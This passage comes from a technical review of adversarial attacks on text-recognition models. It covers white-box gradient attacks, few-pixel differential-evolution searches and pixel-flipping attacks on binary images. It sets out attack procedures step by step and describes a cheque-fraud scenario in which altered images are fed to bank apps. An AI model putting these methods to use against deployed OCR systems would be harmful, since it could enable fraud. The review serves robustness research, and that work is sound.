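where D is the squared L2 size, C is the CTC loss and T is the number of frames. Gradient descent updates λ₁ and λ₂ along with the image. Without the logarithms, the optimiser could shrink the objective to nothing by making both λ's enormous.

For a given image, the best λ₁² is D itself, so the size term has a weight of 1/D, which grows as the perturbation shrinks. The best λ₂² is (C + 1)/T. Substituting both leaves ln D + T ln(C + 1), plus a constant. This expression falls without limit as D approaches zero, where the altered image is the original, so the method works only because the weights adjust gradually. The derivation also assumes that only two alignments of the target have appreciable probability. Yuan and colleagues support this assumption with experiments in which the attack works well for any assumed number of alignments below 50.

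Using learned weights took less than a third of the iterations of the three-step search but produced perturbations 31% larger. The perturbations were only 8% larger on SVT, and 33% larger on IIIT5K-Words with a sixth of the iterations. The faster method suits generating many adversarial examples, for instance to train a recogniser, but the slower search is better for measuring how small a change can fool CRNN.

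### CTC and attention decoders under the same attack

Xu and colleagues extended the approach to attention decoders and five recognisers. Across seven collections of photographs and two of synthetic words, their targeted attacks succeeded on 99.2% to 100% of images and their untargeted attacks on 92.3% to 100%. The untargeted attacks usually took fewer than ten iterations on average, and the targeted ones took about 14 to 61. Yuan and colleagues needed far more iterations for their targeted attacks, but they were replacing whole words.

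It is unclear exactly how difficult the targeted task in Xu and colleagues' main table is. They say the targets differ from the true text by two substitutions. But a later table compares targets one and two edits away on ICDAR 2015, and the main table's figures for that collection look like the one-edit results. Each cell gives the average L2 size and the average number of iterations.

| Recogniser | Main table, described as two edits | Later table, one edit | Later table, two edits |
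|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 1.12 / 13.6 | 1.11 / 14.1 | 1.43 / 26.1 |
| Rosetta | 1.02 / 23.4 | 0.97 / 25.8 | 1.25 / 44.9 |
| STAR-Net | 0.96 / 19.4 | 0.94 / 22.7 | 1.22 / 46.0 |
| RARE | 0.96 / 19.4 | 1.10 / 13.9 | 1.36 / 19.3 |
| TRBA | 1.12 / 39.2 | 1.16 / 42.1 | 1.41 / 72.2 |

RARE's entry in the main table is identical to STAR-Net's, which suggests a copying error. For the other four, the simplest explanation is that the main table shows one-edit attacks. Alternatively, two substitutions may be easier than the mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions in the later table. If the main table does show one edit, its L2 sizes are roughly a fifth smaller than two edits require.

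The targeted success rates on photographs in the main table may be running totals rather than separate rates for each collection. CRNN's 99.97% for ICDAR 2015 can't be the rate for that collection alone, because a single failure among its 1,927 images would lower the rate to 99.95%. All 35 rates fit totals that add the collections in alphabetical order, from CUTE80 to SVT Perspective. If they are running totals, the last figures cover all 7,746 images, with 4 failures for CRNN and 41 for TRBA, and the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on every recogniser. But the sizes and iteration counts would then probably be running averages too, so differences between collections in that table would mean little.

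The derivation by Xu and colleagues also makes two assumptions that don't hold in general. For CTC, they keep only the part of the target up to the last changed character and treat the rest as fixed, but a changed pixel can affect every frame. For attention decoders, they treat the terms for all unchanged characters as constant, but the decoder computes later characters from the one that changed. Their printed loop also leaves out the size penalty, and it stops when the output equals the original text, which would end most attacks after one step.

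They also define success as an edit distance other than zero. That suits an untargeted attack, but in a targeted one it could let any misreading count. They seem to have applied a stricter test, since Rosetta on IIIT5K-Words took 28.7 iterations for targeted attacks and 2.3 for untargeted ones. These gaps don't invalidate the measured rates, which come from running the recognisers, but they make it hard to tell which loss the program actually minimised.

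### What a success rate near 100% establishes

For nearly every crop in these tests, a fairly simple search finds a slightly altered image that the recogniser reads as the attacker's string. High accuracy on ordinary photographs gives little protection, since TRBA, the most accurate of the five recognisers, failed almost as often as CRNN.

These rates are too close to 100% to be used to rank the recognisers, though. Ranking them would require fixing the perturbation size and comparing how many images each recogniser still reads correctly. The average perturbation sizes are an imperfect substitute, because smaller changes might also have worked. Yuan and colleagues' own methods gave averages of 1.58 and 2.15 with the same recogniser and collection.

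A failed attack is also weak evidence that an image is safe. On ICDAR 2003, Xu and colleagues report 100% success against CRNN for targeted attacks but 94.9% for untargeted ones. Making the model read an attacker's chosen wrong word also satisfies the untargeted goal, so the untargeted failures must come from the search for pixel changes rather than from the images' resistance to attack.

Another weakness of the untargeted success rates is that they seem to include images the recogniser misread before the attack. The 99.38% success rate against CRNN on SVT is 643 of 647 images, but CRNN read only 81.6% of that collection correctly before the attack. If any output other than the true text counted as a success, the misread images counted without any perturbation.

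White-box success is also a poor guide to how an attack will do against other models. Xu and colleagues' perturbations fooled a recogniser they were not made for in at most a third of cases. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) reports a larger gap for handwriting recorded as pen strokes. It tested the C&W attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner devised for image classifiers. Song and Shmatikov had adapted the same attack, as had Yuan and colleagues. On the Unipen collection, it cut the accuracy of the network it was computed on to between 0.69% and 5.96%, while the accuracy of a Transformer that was not used to compute it stayed above 93%.

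A white-box attacker can avoid the per-image search by training a network to produce perturbations. *Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition Based on Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 85.28% on ICDAR 2003 and 86.98% on ICDAR 2013 for this method. Once trained, the network needs no gradients from the recogniser, but its success rates are lower than those of the iterative attacks.

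### Transformer recognisers

Gradient attacks have succeeded less consistently on Transformers. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked the small version of TrOCR, which reads lines of handwriting and outputs tokens (whole words or pieces of words). In one example, the attack made TrOCR read "not" as "now" in "A robot may not injure a human being".

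They replaced the sequence loss with one based on margins. At each position it subtracts the target's logit from the highest logit among the other symbols, sets negative results to zero, and then sums over all positions. In the "coat" example, once the blank has probability 0.48 and "a" has 0.47, this loss is zero, while −ln 0.48 is still 0.73. The optimiser can then correct positions that are still wrong or shrink the perturbation. The resulting attack can be fragile, because the target's logit may be only slightly higher than the next one. Beerens and Higham found that their successful targeted perturbations failed when rescaled.

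The untargeted attacks raised TrOCR's character error rate above 1 with changes too faint to see. This rate is the number of edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the true text, so it can exceed 1 when the model inserts extra text, as TrOCR did. The targeted attacks had to change one randomly chosen token to the tenth most likely alternative. The margin-based attack succeeded on 25.7% of images, compared with 8.5% for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, and 8.4% for a method that repeatedly solves a linear approximation.

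A rate of 25.7% looks much better for the recogniser than the figures for CRNN and TRBA, but the attack was weaker. Beerens and Higham allowed at most 50 iterations and used one fixed balance constant for every image, whereas Yuan and colleagues allowed 2,000 iterations for each λ they tried. The tenth most likely token may also be much further behind the top prediction than a substituted letter is. A longer search on the same images would be needed to tell whether the difference comes from a sturdier recogniser or a less thorough attack.

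Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, had a related difficulty with Donut and Pix2Struct, two Transformers that answer questions about a document directly from its image. When they minimised the ordinary training loss, the loss stopped falling before the models gave the target answers. They switched to a margin-based loss similar to Beerens and Higham's, averaged over the tokens, and report that it significantly raised the success rate where the training loss had not been enough. They also rounded the image to whole grey levels after every iteration so that saving it as an ordinary file would preserve the perturbation.

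In work from 2026, causing a chosen error is still harder than causing any error. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, used white-box gradients to design a printed border for a number plate. Under the best conditions, the border cut a plate-reading system's accuracy by 60% but produced the chosen false plate only 18% of the time. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, degraded the output of the document reader DeepSeek-OCR without using gradients but could not make it output chosen text.

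These Transformers read handwriting, documents or number plates, and most of them produce tokens instead of single characters. Their results therefore don't show how well PARSeq, which reads cropped words character by character, would resist the attacks that worked on CRNN and TRBA. PARSeq can also revise its first answer, so the attacker's target text has to appear in the first reading and remain after the revision.

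## Attacks that change only a few pixels

Gradient attacks usually change a large part of the image. According to *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition*, Xu and colleagues' white-box attack altered between 1,131 and 2,346 pixels, depending on the recogniser and the collection. In a crop of 3,200 pixels, that is 35% to 73% of the image. A few-pixel attack limits how many pixels it changes instead of how much it changes each one.

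### Why the number of choices grows so fast

A 32-by-100 greyscale crop has 3,200 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so an attacker who may change one pixel has 819,200 choices. If the new value must be black or white, only 6,400 choices remain, and the attacker can try them all.

With more pixels, trying everything soon becomes impossible. The number of ways to pick k positions out of 3,200 multiplies with the number of values at each position:

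| Pixels changed | Choices with 256 values | Choices with black or white only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 819,200 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 7 | 4.9 × 10³⁷ | 8.7 × 10²² |

At a million queries a second, testing every black-or-white change to seven pixels would take about 2.7 billion years.

Gradient descent does not suit this problem well, because it takes small steps that change many pixels at once. Averaging two seven-pixel perturbations usually produces one that changes fourteen pixels, which exceeds the limit. Changing the seven pixels with the largest gradients is also unreliable, because gradients approximate the effect of small changes and these changes are large.

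The effect of changing one pixel can also depend on which other pixels are changed. Suppose changing either of two pixels alone lowers a margin by 0.02, but changing both lowers it by 0.10, while changing a third pixel alone lowers it by 0.03. An attacker who tests pixels one at a time picks the third and may never find the pair.

### Differential evolution

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used differential evolution to attack image classifiers. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to find better ones. It needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients, so it works with score-based access.

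For a greyscale image, the search runs as follows:

1. Write each candidate as a list of positions and values. One pixel takes three numbers (row, column and new value), so a seven-pixel candidate is a list of 21.
2. Create a population of random candidates. Apply each to a fresh copy of the image and record the model's probabilities.
3. For each candidate, called the parent, pick three others, a, b and c, and compute a child: a + F × (b − c). F is a constant that sets the size of the step.
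4. Round the child's numbers, and move any that fall outside the image or the range of grey levels back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Query the model with the child. If the child scores better than its parent, it takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the attack succeeds or the generations run out.

Many versions add a crossover step, in which the child copies some of its numbers from the parent. Su and colleagues leave it out.

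Here is one generation with made-up numbers. A recogniser reads a crop as "shop" with probability 0.90, and the attacker wants to lower that probability by changing one pixel. The population has four candidates, and F is 0.5.

| Parent (row, column, value) | P("shop") | Child | P("shop") with child | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 50, 240) | 0.82 | B + 0.5(C − D) = (18, 50, 230) | 0.85 | A |
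| B = (14, 58, 200) | 0.74 | A + 0.5(D − C) = (6, 58, 210) | 0.83 | B |
| C = (20, 30, 100) | 0.90 | B + 0.5(A − D) = (13, 60, 255) | 0.61 | child |
| D = (12, 46, 40) | 0.88 | A + 0.5(B − C) = (7, 64, 255) | 0.79 | child |

The last two children had values of 300 and 290, which step 4 cuts to 255. After four queries, the lowest probability has fallen from 0.74 to 0.61 and the average from 0.835 to 0.74. The recogniser still reads "shop", so the search continues. Each child competes only with its own parent, which keeps the population varied. A, for example, survives even though it is now the worst of the four.

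The difference b − c sets the length of each step. Early on, the candidates lie far apart, so the children land all over the image. Once the survivors gather around a few promising spots, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The finer search helps only if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects, because otherwise a child near a good candidate would be no better than a random guess.

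Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign instead of a minus between the last two candidates. This is presumably a misprint, because a plus sign would double the coordinates on average and push the children towards the bottom right corner. It would put A's child at row 30, column 96. *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (2022), which studies the one-pixel attack on four-character CAPTCHA images, uses the minus sign.

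*When Vision Fails* (2023) uses the same search to attack text recognition, but changes the text instead of the pixels. It adds accents and similar marks before a program renders the text as an image. Each candidate lists which marks to add and where. If a position rounds to a negative number, the attack skips that mark, so a candidate can add fewer marks than the limit.

### Which score to lower

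An attacker can guide the search with any of several scores from a text recogniser, but the obvious one, the probability of the whole word, can mislead the search. Suppose the recogniser gives each letter of a five-letter word a probability of 0.95. One candidate change lowers every letter to 0.80, which reduces the word's probability to 0.80⁵ = 0.33. Another lowers only the fifth letter, to 0.55, which reduces the word's probability to 0.45. A search that minimises the word's probability selects the first candidate, although none of its letters is close to changing. The second is much closer to success, because one more small change could make another character the most probable in the fifth position.

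For an untargeted attack, the smallest margin across character positions is therefore a better guide than the probability of the whole word. An attacker who sees only one confidence score for the whole word can't measure these margins.

Su and colleagues stopped their targeted attacks when the target label's probability passed 50%, since no other label could then be ahead. They stopped their untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, when the true label fell below 5%, and then checked whether another label had overtaken it. A text recogniser can still output a long word whose probability is below 5%, so the attacker should stop when the decoded string changes.

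### What the search costs

Su and colleagues used 400 candidates, at most 100 generations and F = 0.5. The starting population takes 400 queries and each generation another 400, so the limit is

400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 queries per image

On average, the attacks took 12,400 to 25,600 queries (31 to 64 generations), depending on the network. Xu and colleagues' white-box attacks took dozens of gradient steps at most.

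Differential evolution with these settings would be wasteful for one greyscale pixel limited to black or white. Trying all 6,400 changes takes about half as much computation as the lowest of those averages and finds any solution that exists. Su and colleagues had a much larger space to search. Their main test images, from the CIFAR-10 collection, have 32 by 32 pixels in colour, which gives 17 billion ways to change one pixel.

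The headline success rates for untargeted one-pixel attacks on three networks are 63.5% to 72.9%. These tests used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some images already contained blur, rotation or stray bad pixels, and included images that the networks misread before the attack. On the original CIFAR-10, with only correctly classified images, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%. One-pixel attacks on the network AlexNet succeeded in 16.0% of cases, using ImageNet photographs resized to 227 by 227 pixels.

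On the modified CIFAR-10 images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against one network from 68.7% to 86.5%, and the rate for targeted attacks from 19.8% to 40.6%. All of these networks choose one label for the whole image. In a word, an attacker can cause an error in any of several characters, but the pixels that affect one character may have little effect on the others.

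### Seven pixels against a word

Yikun Xu, Dai and Cao (2021) introduced the few-pixel attack to scene text in *Less Is Better*. (Yikun Xu is not the Xu of the white-box attacks.) Their attack uses only the recogniser's output probabilities and changes very few pixels. They say that recurrent layers then carry the effect along the word. Yikun Xu and colleagues (2023) developed the method further in *The Best Protection is Attack* to protect privacy. Someone could alter a photograph before publishing it, so that programs can't easily collect the names or numbers in it.

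The later attack changes the search in two ways, the first of which is when a child replaces its parent. Ordinary differential evolution scores the whole generation before replacing any parents, so the attacker can send all the queries in parallel. A variant called dynamic differential evolution replaces each parent as soon as its child does better, so the next child can build on the improvement. According to the review, the variant uses fewer queries and less memory, but usually takes longer and is more likely to get stuck at a solution that no small step improves.

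Yikun Xu and colleagues' version, AD²E (Adaptive-Discrete Differential Evolution), switches between two ways of updating its candidates. At each generation, it estimates whether any candidate is close to succeeding. If so, it updates the candidates one by one to finish quickly. If not, it updates the whole generation in parallel. When the search appears stuck, it stops to save time.

The other change is to search a discrete space instead of a continuous one, which Yikun Xu and colleagues say greatly reduces the number of queries. For example, cutting each pixel's allowed values from 256 to two makes the search space for seven pixels 128⁷ (about 560 trillion) times smaller. The attack may lose little effectiveness, because if a pixel's effect grows steadily with the size of the change, the best value is always at one end of the range. This would not hold for a pixel whose effect peaks at a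 medium grey.

For both attacks, each cell below gives the number of pixels changed and then the success rate in per cent, as reported in the review. All the images are cropped words, and the recognisers date from 2015 to 2019.

| Recogniser | Attack from | ICDAR 2013 | ICDAR 2015 | IIIT5K-Words | CUTE80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 2021 | 7 / 98.0 | 7 / 99.4 | 7 / 98.3 | 6 / 99.5 |
| CRNN | 2023 | 5 / 99.7 | 5 / 100 | 7 / 99.8 | 7 / 100 |
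| Rosetta | 2021 | 6 / 99.6 | 7 / 100 | 7 / 98.8 | 6 / 100 |
| Rosetta | 2023 | 5 / 100 | 7 / 100 | 7 / 99.7 | 4 / 100 |
| STAR-Net | 2021 | 7 / 97.7 | 7 / 97.6 | 7 / 96.7 | 4 / 98.5 |
| STAR-Net | 2023 | 6 / 98.5 | 7 / 99.0 | 7 / 98.1 | 6 / 99.5 |
| TRBA | 2021 | 7 / 95.7 | 7 / 97.2 | 7 / 94.7 | 7 / 97.2 |
| TRBA | 2023 | 6 / 97.5 | 7 / 98.5 | 7 / 97.2 | 7 / 100 |

Seven pixels are about 0.2% of a 3,200-pixel crop. Seven is the largest number in the table and appears in 21 of the 32 cells, so it may be the limit the attackers set rather than the average number they needed. The 2023 attack succeeded at least as often as the 2021 attack in every comparison, but it didn't always use fewer pixels.

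These success rates probably exclude the crops that each recogniser misread before the attack. No whole number of successes out of CUTE80's 288 crops rounds to 99.5% or 98.5%, so the attackers must have tested fewer crops.

The few-pixel attack did better than the white-box attack in some cases. On ICDAR 2013, the review lists 93.5% for Xu and colleagues' white-box attack on TRBA and 97.5% for AD²E. This doesn't show that probabilities are more useful to an attacker than gradients, because Xu and colleagues allowed only small changes to each pixel, while a few-pixel attacker can turn a black pixel white. The white-box counts may also contain an error, since the figures for STAR-Net and TRBA on ICDAR 2015 are identical to those on CUTE80.

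The review classes AD²E as untargeted only, so its results, at least, don't cover attacks that force the model to read one chosen word. Doing that with seven pixels would be much harder.

Yikun Xu and colleagues also attacked Baidu-OCR, a commercial service. They report higher success rates than existing methods "by a large margin". That comparison dates from 2023, and a commercial service can change its model at any time. The method also relies on differential evolution, which compares probabilities in its selection step. Sun and colleagues point out that a deployed generative document reader returns only a string, so there are no probabilities to compare.

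In *Towards Irreversible Attack*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) extend population-based search to newer recognisers. They criticise earlier attacks for clustering the pixels they alter and changing only a few characters. Their search attacks every character, and they report better results with it on recent models.

### Black-and-white images

Many document systems convert a scan to pure black and white before reading it. A dense attack then fails because rounding removes any small change in brightness. The attacker can only flip pixels between black and white, and so has to choose which ones to flip.

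*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses a greedy search. In its simplest form, the search flips each pixel in turn, records how far the probability of the correct label falls, and keeps the flip that lowers it most. It then repeats the process on the new image. An MNIST digit, a handwritten numeral of 28 by 28 pixels, requires 784 queries per flip, or 5,488 for seven flips. Testing every combination of seven pixels would take far more queries, but the greedy search can miss pairs of pixels that are effective only when flipped together.

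Their full method, SCAR, saves queries by first testing the pixels most likely to work. These are the eight neighbours of the last pixel flipped, and any pixel that had a large effect in the previous round. If flipping one of them lowers the probability by more than 0.1, SCAR makes that flip and skips the rest. Otherwise it tests all the pixels on the boundaries between black and white.

Like differential evolution, the shortcut relies on nearby pixels having similar effects. Balkanski and colleagues mapped these effects for the printed word "idle" and found that most pixels with a large effect were next to at least one other such pixel. They also found that most flips raised the recogniser's confidence in the correct word, so flipping pixels at random would mostly have helped the recogniser.

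Their results cover both single characters and longer text:

| System attacked | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained on MNIST | one handwritten digit | misread 80% of images after at most 7 of 784 pixels flipped |
| Tesseract 4.1.1 | a printed four-letter word | misread about half of 100 words after one flipped pixel |
| Commercial cheque readers | an amount in figures and in words | misread 19 of 111 cheques as the same wrong amount |

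The 80% in the first row is for the simple greedy search, and SCAR came very close to it with far fewer queries. Balkanski and colleagues also attacked a CTC recogniser for handwritten numbers of two to eight digits. Those images had about 50,000 pixels, so the simple search would need about 50,000 queries for every flip.

The Tesseract result is the most striking for words, and the test was fairly strict. An attack counted only if Tesseract output another English word, so turning "one" into "oe" was a failure. This rule may explain why SCAR never got close to 100% on Tesseract, since many words differ from every other word by more than one letter. Short words have more words one letter away than long words do, so a single-pixel attack would probably succeed less often on a test set of eight-letter words.

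Cheques are harder to attack because one model reads the figures, another reads the words, and the system flags the cheque if they disagree. Balkanski and colleagues first ran an untargeted attack on both models to raise the probability of other amounts. They then chose the wrong amount with the highest probability across both models and attacked each model again with that amount as the target. In one case, both models read a $401 cheque as $701 with at least 80% confidence.

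For the cheques that both models misread with at least 50% confidence, the attack flipped an average of 11.77 pixels in the figures and 14.85 in the words. It took 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words, or 10,372 per cheque. Balkanski and colleagues report that 76.5% of successful attacks reached this confidence, but no whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage. They expect a criminal to feed the altered image file to the bank's app in place of the phone's camera picture, rather than print the cheque, so that every pixel arrives unchanged.

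The review describes ECoBA, a related attack on character classifiers that Bayram and Barner published in 2023. It tests every pixel and makes two ranked lists, one of background pixels to turn white and one of character pixels to turn black. It then flips pixels in pairs, one from each list, so the number of white pixels stays the same. Each pair adds two to the L0 norm of the perturbation. The review says that the L0 norm doesn't change, but this is true only of the image's L0 norm, which counts its white pixels.

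### Is there a guaranteed number of flips?

It would be useful to know that some small number of flips always suffices. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no such guarantee can hold for every classifier. For images of d pixels and m classes, there is a simple linear classifier under which every class contains an image that keeps its label after

d/4 − √(2d ln m)/2

flips, whichever pixels the attacker chooses. With the 784 pixels and ten classes of MNIST, the formula gives 166.

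The proof builds the classifier by giving each class a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one per pixel. To score an image for a class, the classifier multiplies each pixel by the matching entry in the class's pattern and adds up the results. An image identical to its class's pattern scores d, the number of pixels, for that class. It scores close to zero for any other class, because two random patterns agree on about half the pixels, so the margin is about d. Flipping a pixel on which the two patterns differ lowers the correct score by 2 and raises the rival's by 2. Each flip therefore reduces the margin by at most 4, and the attacker needs about d/4 flips. The square root allows for patterns that agree on more than half the pixels by chance.

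This covers only the most robust image in each class. Balkanski and colleagues have a weaker result for a typical image. They show that there is a two-class linear classifier under which a random image in either class withstands an average of at least √d/8 flips, where d is the number of pixels. That bound is only 3.5 flips for 784 pixels and about 7 for 3,200.

Both theorems concern classifiers built for the proof, and a random image looks like static rather than a letter. The networks in the experiments were fooled by far fewer than 166 flips. The theorems disprove the claim that a few flips will fool any system, but they don't show how to build an accurate recogniser that is equally resistant.

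### Random search

Differential evolution and greedy search both use what earlier queries found. Random guessing is a simple way to test whether that helps. Su and colleagues compared the two for untargeted one-pixel attacks on the modified CIFAR-10 images:

| Network | Differential evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

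Random guessing works surprisingly well on the first two networks. Su and colleagues conclude that pixels able to change the label are quite common for these networks. If 1% of all possible changes fool a network, a hundred random guesses have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

The advantage of differential evolution over random search depends on how many queries each method made, which they report unclearly. They describe the random search as 100 attempts per image, but also say that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. Their settings for differential evolution allow only about 40,000. If the random search had just 100 attempts, part of its disadvantage comes from making far fewer queries.

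A better random search keeps the changes that help. SimBA, an existing attack that Balkanski and colleagues adapted to black-and-white images, flips a random pixel and keeps the change if the model's probability for the correct label falls. Its success rate levelled off at about 40% on MNIST digits and was below 20% on multi-digit handwritten numbers. SimBA accepts any flip that helps even slightly, so it soon uses up the number of flips allowed. On the multi-digit numbers, it also spread its flips over different digits, which lowered the model's confidence in several of them without making it misread any.

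Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this problem in *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random search for attacking image classifiers. It fixes the number of changed pixels from the start. At each step it swaps some of the chosen pixels for random new ones, picks new values for them, and keeps the new set if it scores better. A pixel that contributes little can therefore drop out later. The search swaps fewer pixels as it proceeds. Each step uses one query, while each generation of Su and colleagues' search uses 400.

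For word images, such a search would be a natural alternative to AD²E, since both need only the model's scores. A fair comparison would give both methods the same pixel limit, allowed values and number of queries. The number of queries matters because an inefficient method can still reach 98% if it has enough of them.

### How visible the changes are

An attack that changes only a few pixels can still be easy to see. In Su and colleagues' one-pixel attacks, the average change per colour channel was between 123 and 158 levels out of 255. Changing seven pixels in a greyscale crop by 128 levels each gives an L2 size of about 2.6, well above the averages for Xu and colleagues' dense attacks.

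People may see a change to a few pixels very differently from a dense perturbation. A dense perturbation of two or three grey levels looks like faint noise or nothing at all, while a white pixel in the middle of a black letter looks like a dot. In a crop 32 pixels high, that dot is one thirty-second of the crop's height, so it would be a centimetre tall on a shop sign where the crop covers 32 centimetres.

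Su and colleagues use the number of changed pixels as a rough measure of how noticeable an attack is, and do not limit how much each pixel can change. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) criticises their one-pixel attack for this and notes that its score has no term to control distortion. Such a term is easy to add because differential evolution can minimise any score the attacker can compute. But a heavier penalty on large changes leaves fewer solutions, so the attacker may need to change more pixels.

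Balkanski and colleagues make the changes less visible by restricting which pixels can be flipped. Their simplest search produced few flips, but these stood out as isolated specks. SCAR's boundary rule lets it flip a white pixel only if at least one of its eight neighbours is black, and a black pixel only if at least one is white. Each flip therefore adds or removes a pixel at the edge of a stroke, which looks like slightly uneven ink. The attack needs more flips under this rule, which increases its L0 size, but the result is less noticeable.

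They still allow a generous number of flips, up to a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. If the word "shop" had 400 ink pixels, an average of 100 per letter, the attacker could flip 20, enough to thicken or thin one letter visibly. Balkanski and colleagues call the changes to the cheques unnoticeable, while the review lists visible perturbations as a weakness of the method. Both descriptions could be fair, because a dozen flipped pixels are easy to overlook on a cheque image 1,000 pixels wide and much easier to spot in a 28-by-28-pixel digit.

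Tests with people could settle such disagreements. *When Vision Fails* requires evidence that people can still understand the attacked text, separate from evidence that the attack affects the model. Su et al. and Balkanski et al. instead rely on pixel counts and example images.

A useful test would check whether people still read the original word and whether they notice that someone has altered the image. Seven dots rarely hide a word, so people would probably still read the original after most few-pixel attacks. Numbers are a possible exception, because a single dark speck in "1000" can look like a decimal point, and then the recogniser and the person may make the same mistake. Whether people notice the alteration matters less on a street sign, where dirt and scratches are normal, than on a clean scan, where isolated dots look odd and smoothing filters can often remove them.

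## How far a local change spreads along the word

A dot on one letter can affect how a recogniser reads the letters around it. This was less likely in older systems such as the legacy version of Tesseract, which, as Song and Shmatikov describe it, cut the image into single characters and classified each one separately. A change over one letter could alter only that letter, as long as the cuts stayed in the same places. Modern recognisers process the whole word together, so a change can reach other letters through overlapping strips of the image, through recurrent or self-attention layers, or through a decoder that uses its own earlier output. In recognisers that straighten the text, the change can also shift the warp and so move every letter.

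### From one pixel to other letters

Each CRNN frame depends on a strip up to 46 pixels wide, so a changed pixel can affect any frame whose centre lies within 23 pixels. In an eight-letter word that fills a 100-pixel crop, each letter is about 12.5 pixels wide, so a pixel in the middle of one letter can affect frames across the whole of each adjacent letter and part of the next one out. In a three-letter word filling the same crop, it can affect only frames over the near edges of the adjacent letters. The influence is usually weaker towards the edge of the strip, because a pixel there affects the frame through fewer combinations of filter positions. Rosetta's convolutional network is much deeper, and its strip is wider than the whole crop.

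Recurrent layers carry a change further, one frame at a time. At each frame, an LSTM keeps part of its stored state and adds new information. If 80% of a disturbance survived each step, about half would remain after three frames, the width of one letter in an eight-letter word, and 2% after seventeen. Self-attention layers such as PARSeq's don't pass information frame by frame, so distance along the word matters less.

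In Tesseract's newer network, nearly all the spread comes from the recurrent layers. The layer sizes that Song and Shmatikov list imply that each frame covers a strip five pixels wide and that the strips start three pixels apart, so each pixel enters one or two frames. Three LSTM layers then process the line, the first from left to right, the second from right to left and the third from left to right. After the first two, every frame can depend on every pixel.

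A change in the scores doesn't always change the text. Suppose a few dark pixels over the "a" in "coat" lower the margin for "a" by 4 and the margins for "o" and "t" by 0.6. If every margin started at 3, only the "a" changes, although all three margins fell. If the margin for "t" started at only 0.5, the "t" changes too.

### Errors that pass through the decoder

An attention decoder can spread an error further along the word because it uses each character it outputs to choose the next. *FLAMA* (2026), which presents a white-box attack on text and speech recognisers, notes that an early shift in where the decoder attends may carry over to later steps and cause more errors.

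These errors spread only towards the end of the word. The decoder in *NRTR* (2018), an early Transformer recogniser, gives later positions an attention score of minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each character can then depend only on the characters before it. An attack on the last letter of a word can't change the first letter through such a decoder, but it still can through the overlapping strips or the layers before the decoder. PARSeq's revision step is an exception, because it also uses later characters.

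Tests on unattacked images give some idea of how much the earlier characters matter. *Pure Transformer with Integrated Experts for Scene Text Recognition* (2022) examined five-letter words in which a recogniser got exactly one character wrong, even though it received the correct earlier characters at every step. The first character was wrong most often. When the model learned to output words backwards, the last character was wrong most often, so the cause was decoding order rather than position in the word. *Context Perception Parallel Decoder for Scene Text Recognition* (2023) compared a decoder that uses earlier characters with one that outputs all characters at once. The second decoder's accuracy was 1.89% lower, which the paper attributes mainly to the loss of the earlier characters.

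The first character may be a good place to attack an attention decoder, because the decoder has the least context there and any error passes to every later step.

Context can also lead a decoder to output letters that aren't in the image. Bautista and Atienza describe a left-to-right decoder, trained only on letters and digits, that read ten characters with high confidence, then reached an exclamation mark and added "ly" to the end of the word. A right-to-left decoder would have reached the mark first, with no letters as context. In another example, a left-to-right decoder read an unclear "N" correctly after outputting "OPE", but a right-to-left decoder read it as two l's.

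The same dependence on context might undo an attack. Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, found that decoders of this kind tend to replace unusual strings with familiar ones, for example reading "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES". On rare words with rare letter combinations, the decoder was more confident in its wrong answers than on more ordinary words, and it attended less to the image and more to the characters it had already output. SVTRv2, which uses CTC, read 2.5 percentage points more of these rare words correctly than PARSeq.

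If an attacker turns one letter of a common word into nonsense, an attention decoder may restore the letter from context. If the change makes the word resemble another common word, the decoder may output that word instead. Zhang tested ordinary photographs, so the size of either effect under attack is unknown.

Evidence from long texts is more ambiguous. *FlexReader* (2026) attributes the lower accuracy on long texts of decoders that output one character at a time to accumulating errors. But all the decoders it compares lose accuracy on longer texts, and some loss would occur even if errors never spread. A recogniser that gets each character right 98% of the time, independently of the others, reads 90% of five-character strings correctly but only 67% of 20-character strings.

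### Single edits to strings of digits

Yuan and colleagues looked directly at which labels change during an attack. They joined handwritten digits from MNIST into strings, fitted each string into a 32 by 100 pixel box, and trained their CTC recogniser on these images. They examined 100 adversarial images for each of four operations.

The strings below are their examples. The frame labels are a simplified illustration that starts from "2-4-5--0-0", which collapses to "24500".

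| Operation | Target | Frame labels after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 294500 | 294-5--0-0 |
| Repeated insertion | 245500 | 2-4-5-50-0 |
| Substitution | 29500 | 2-9-5--0-0 |
| Deletion | 2400 | 2-4----0-0 |

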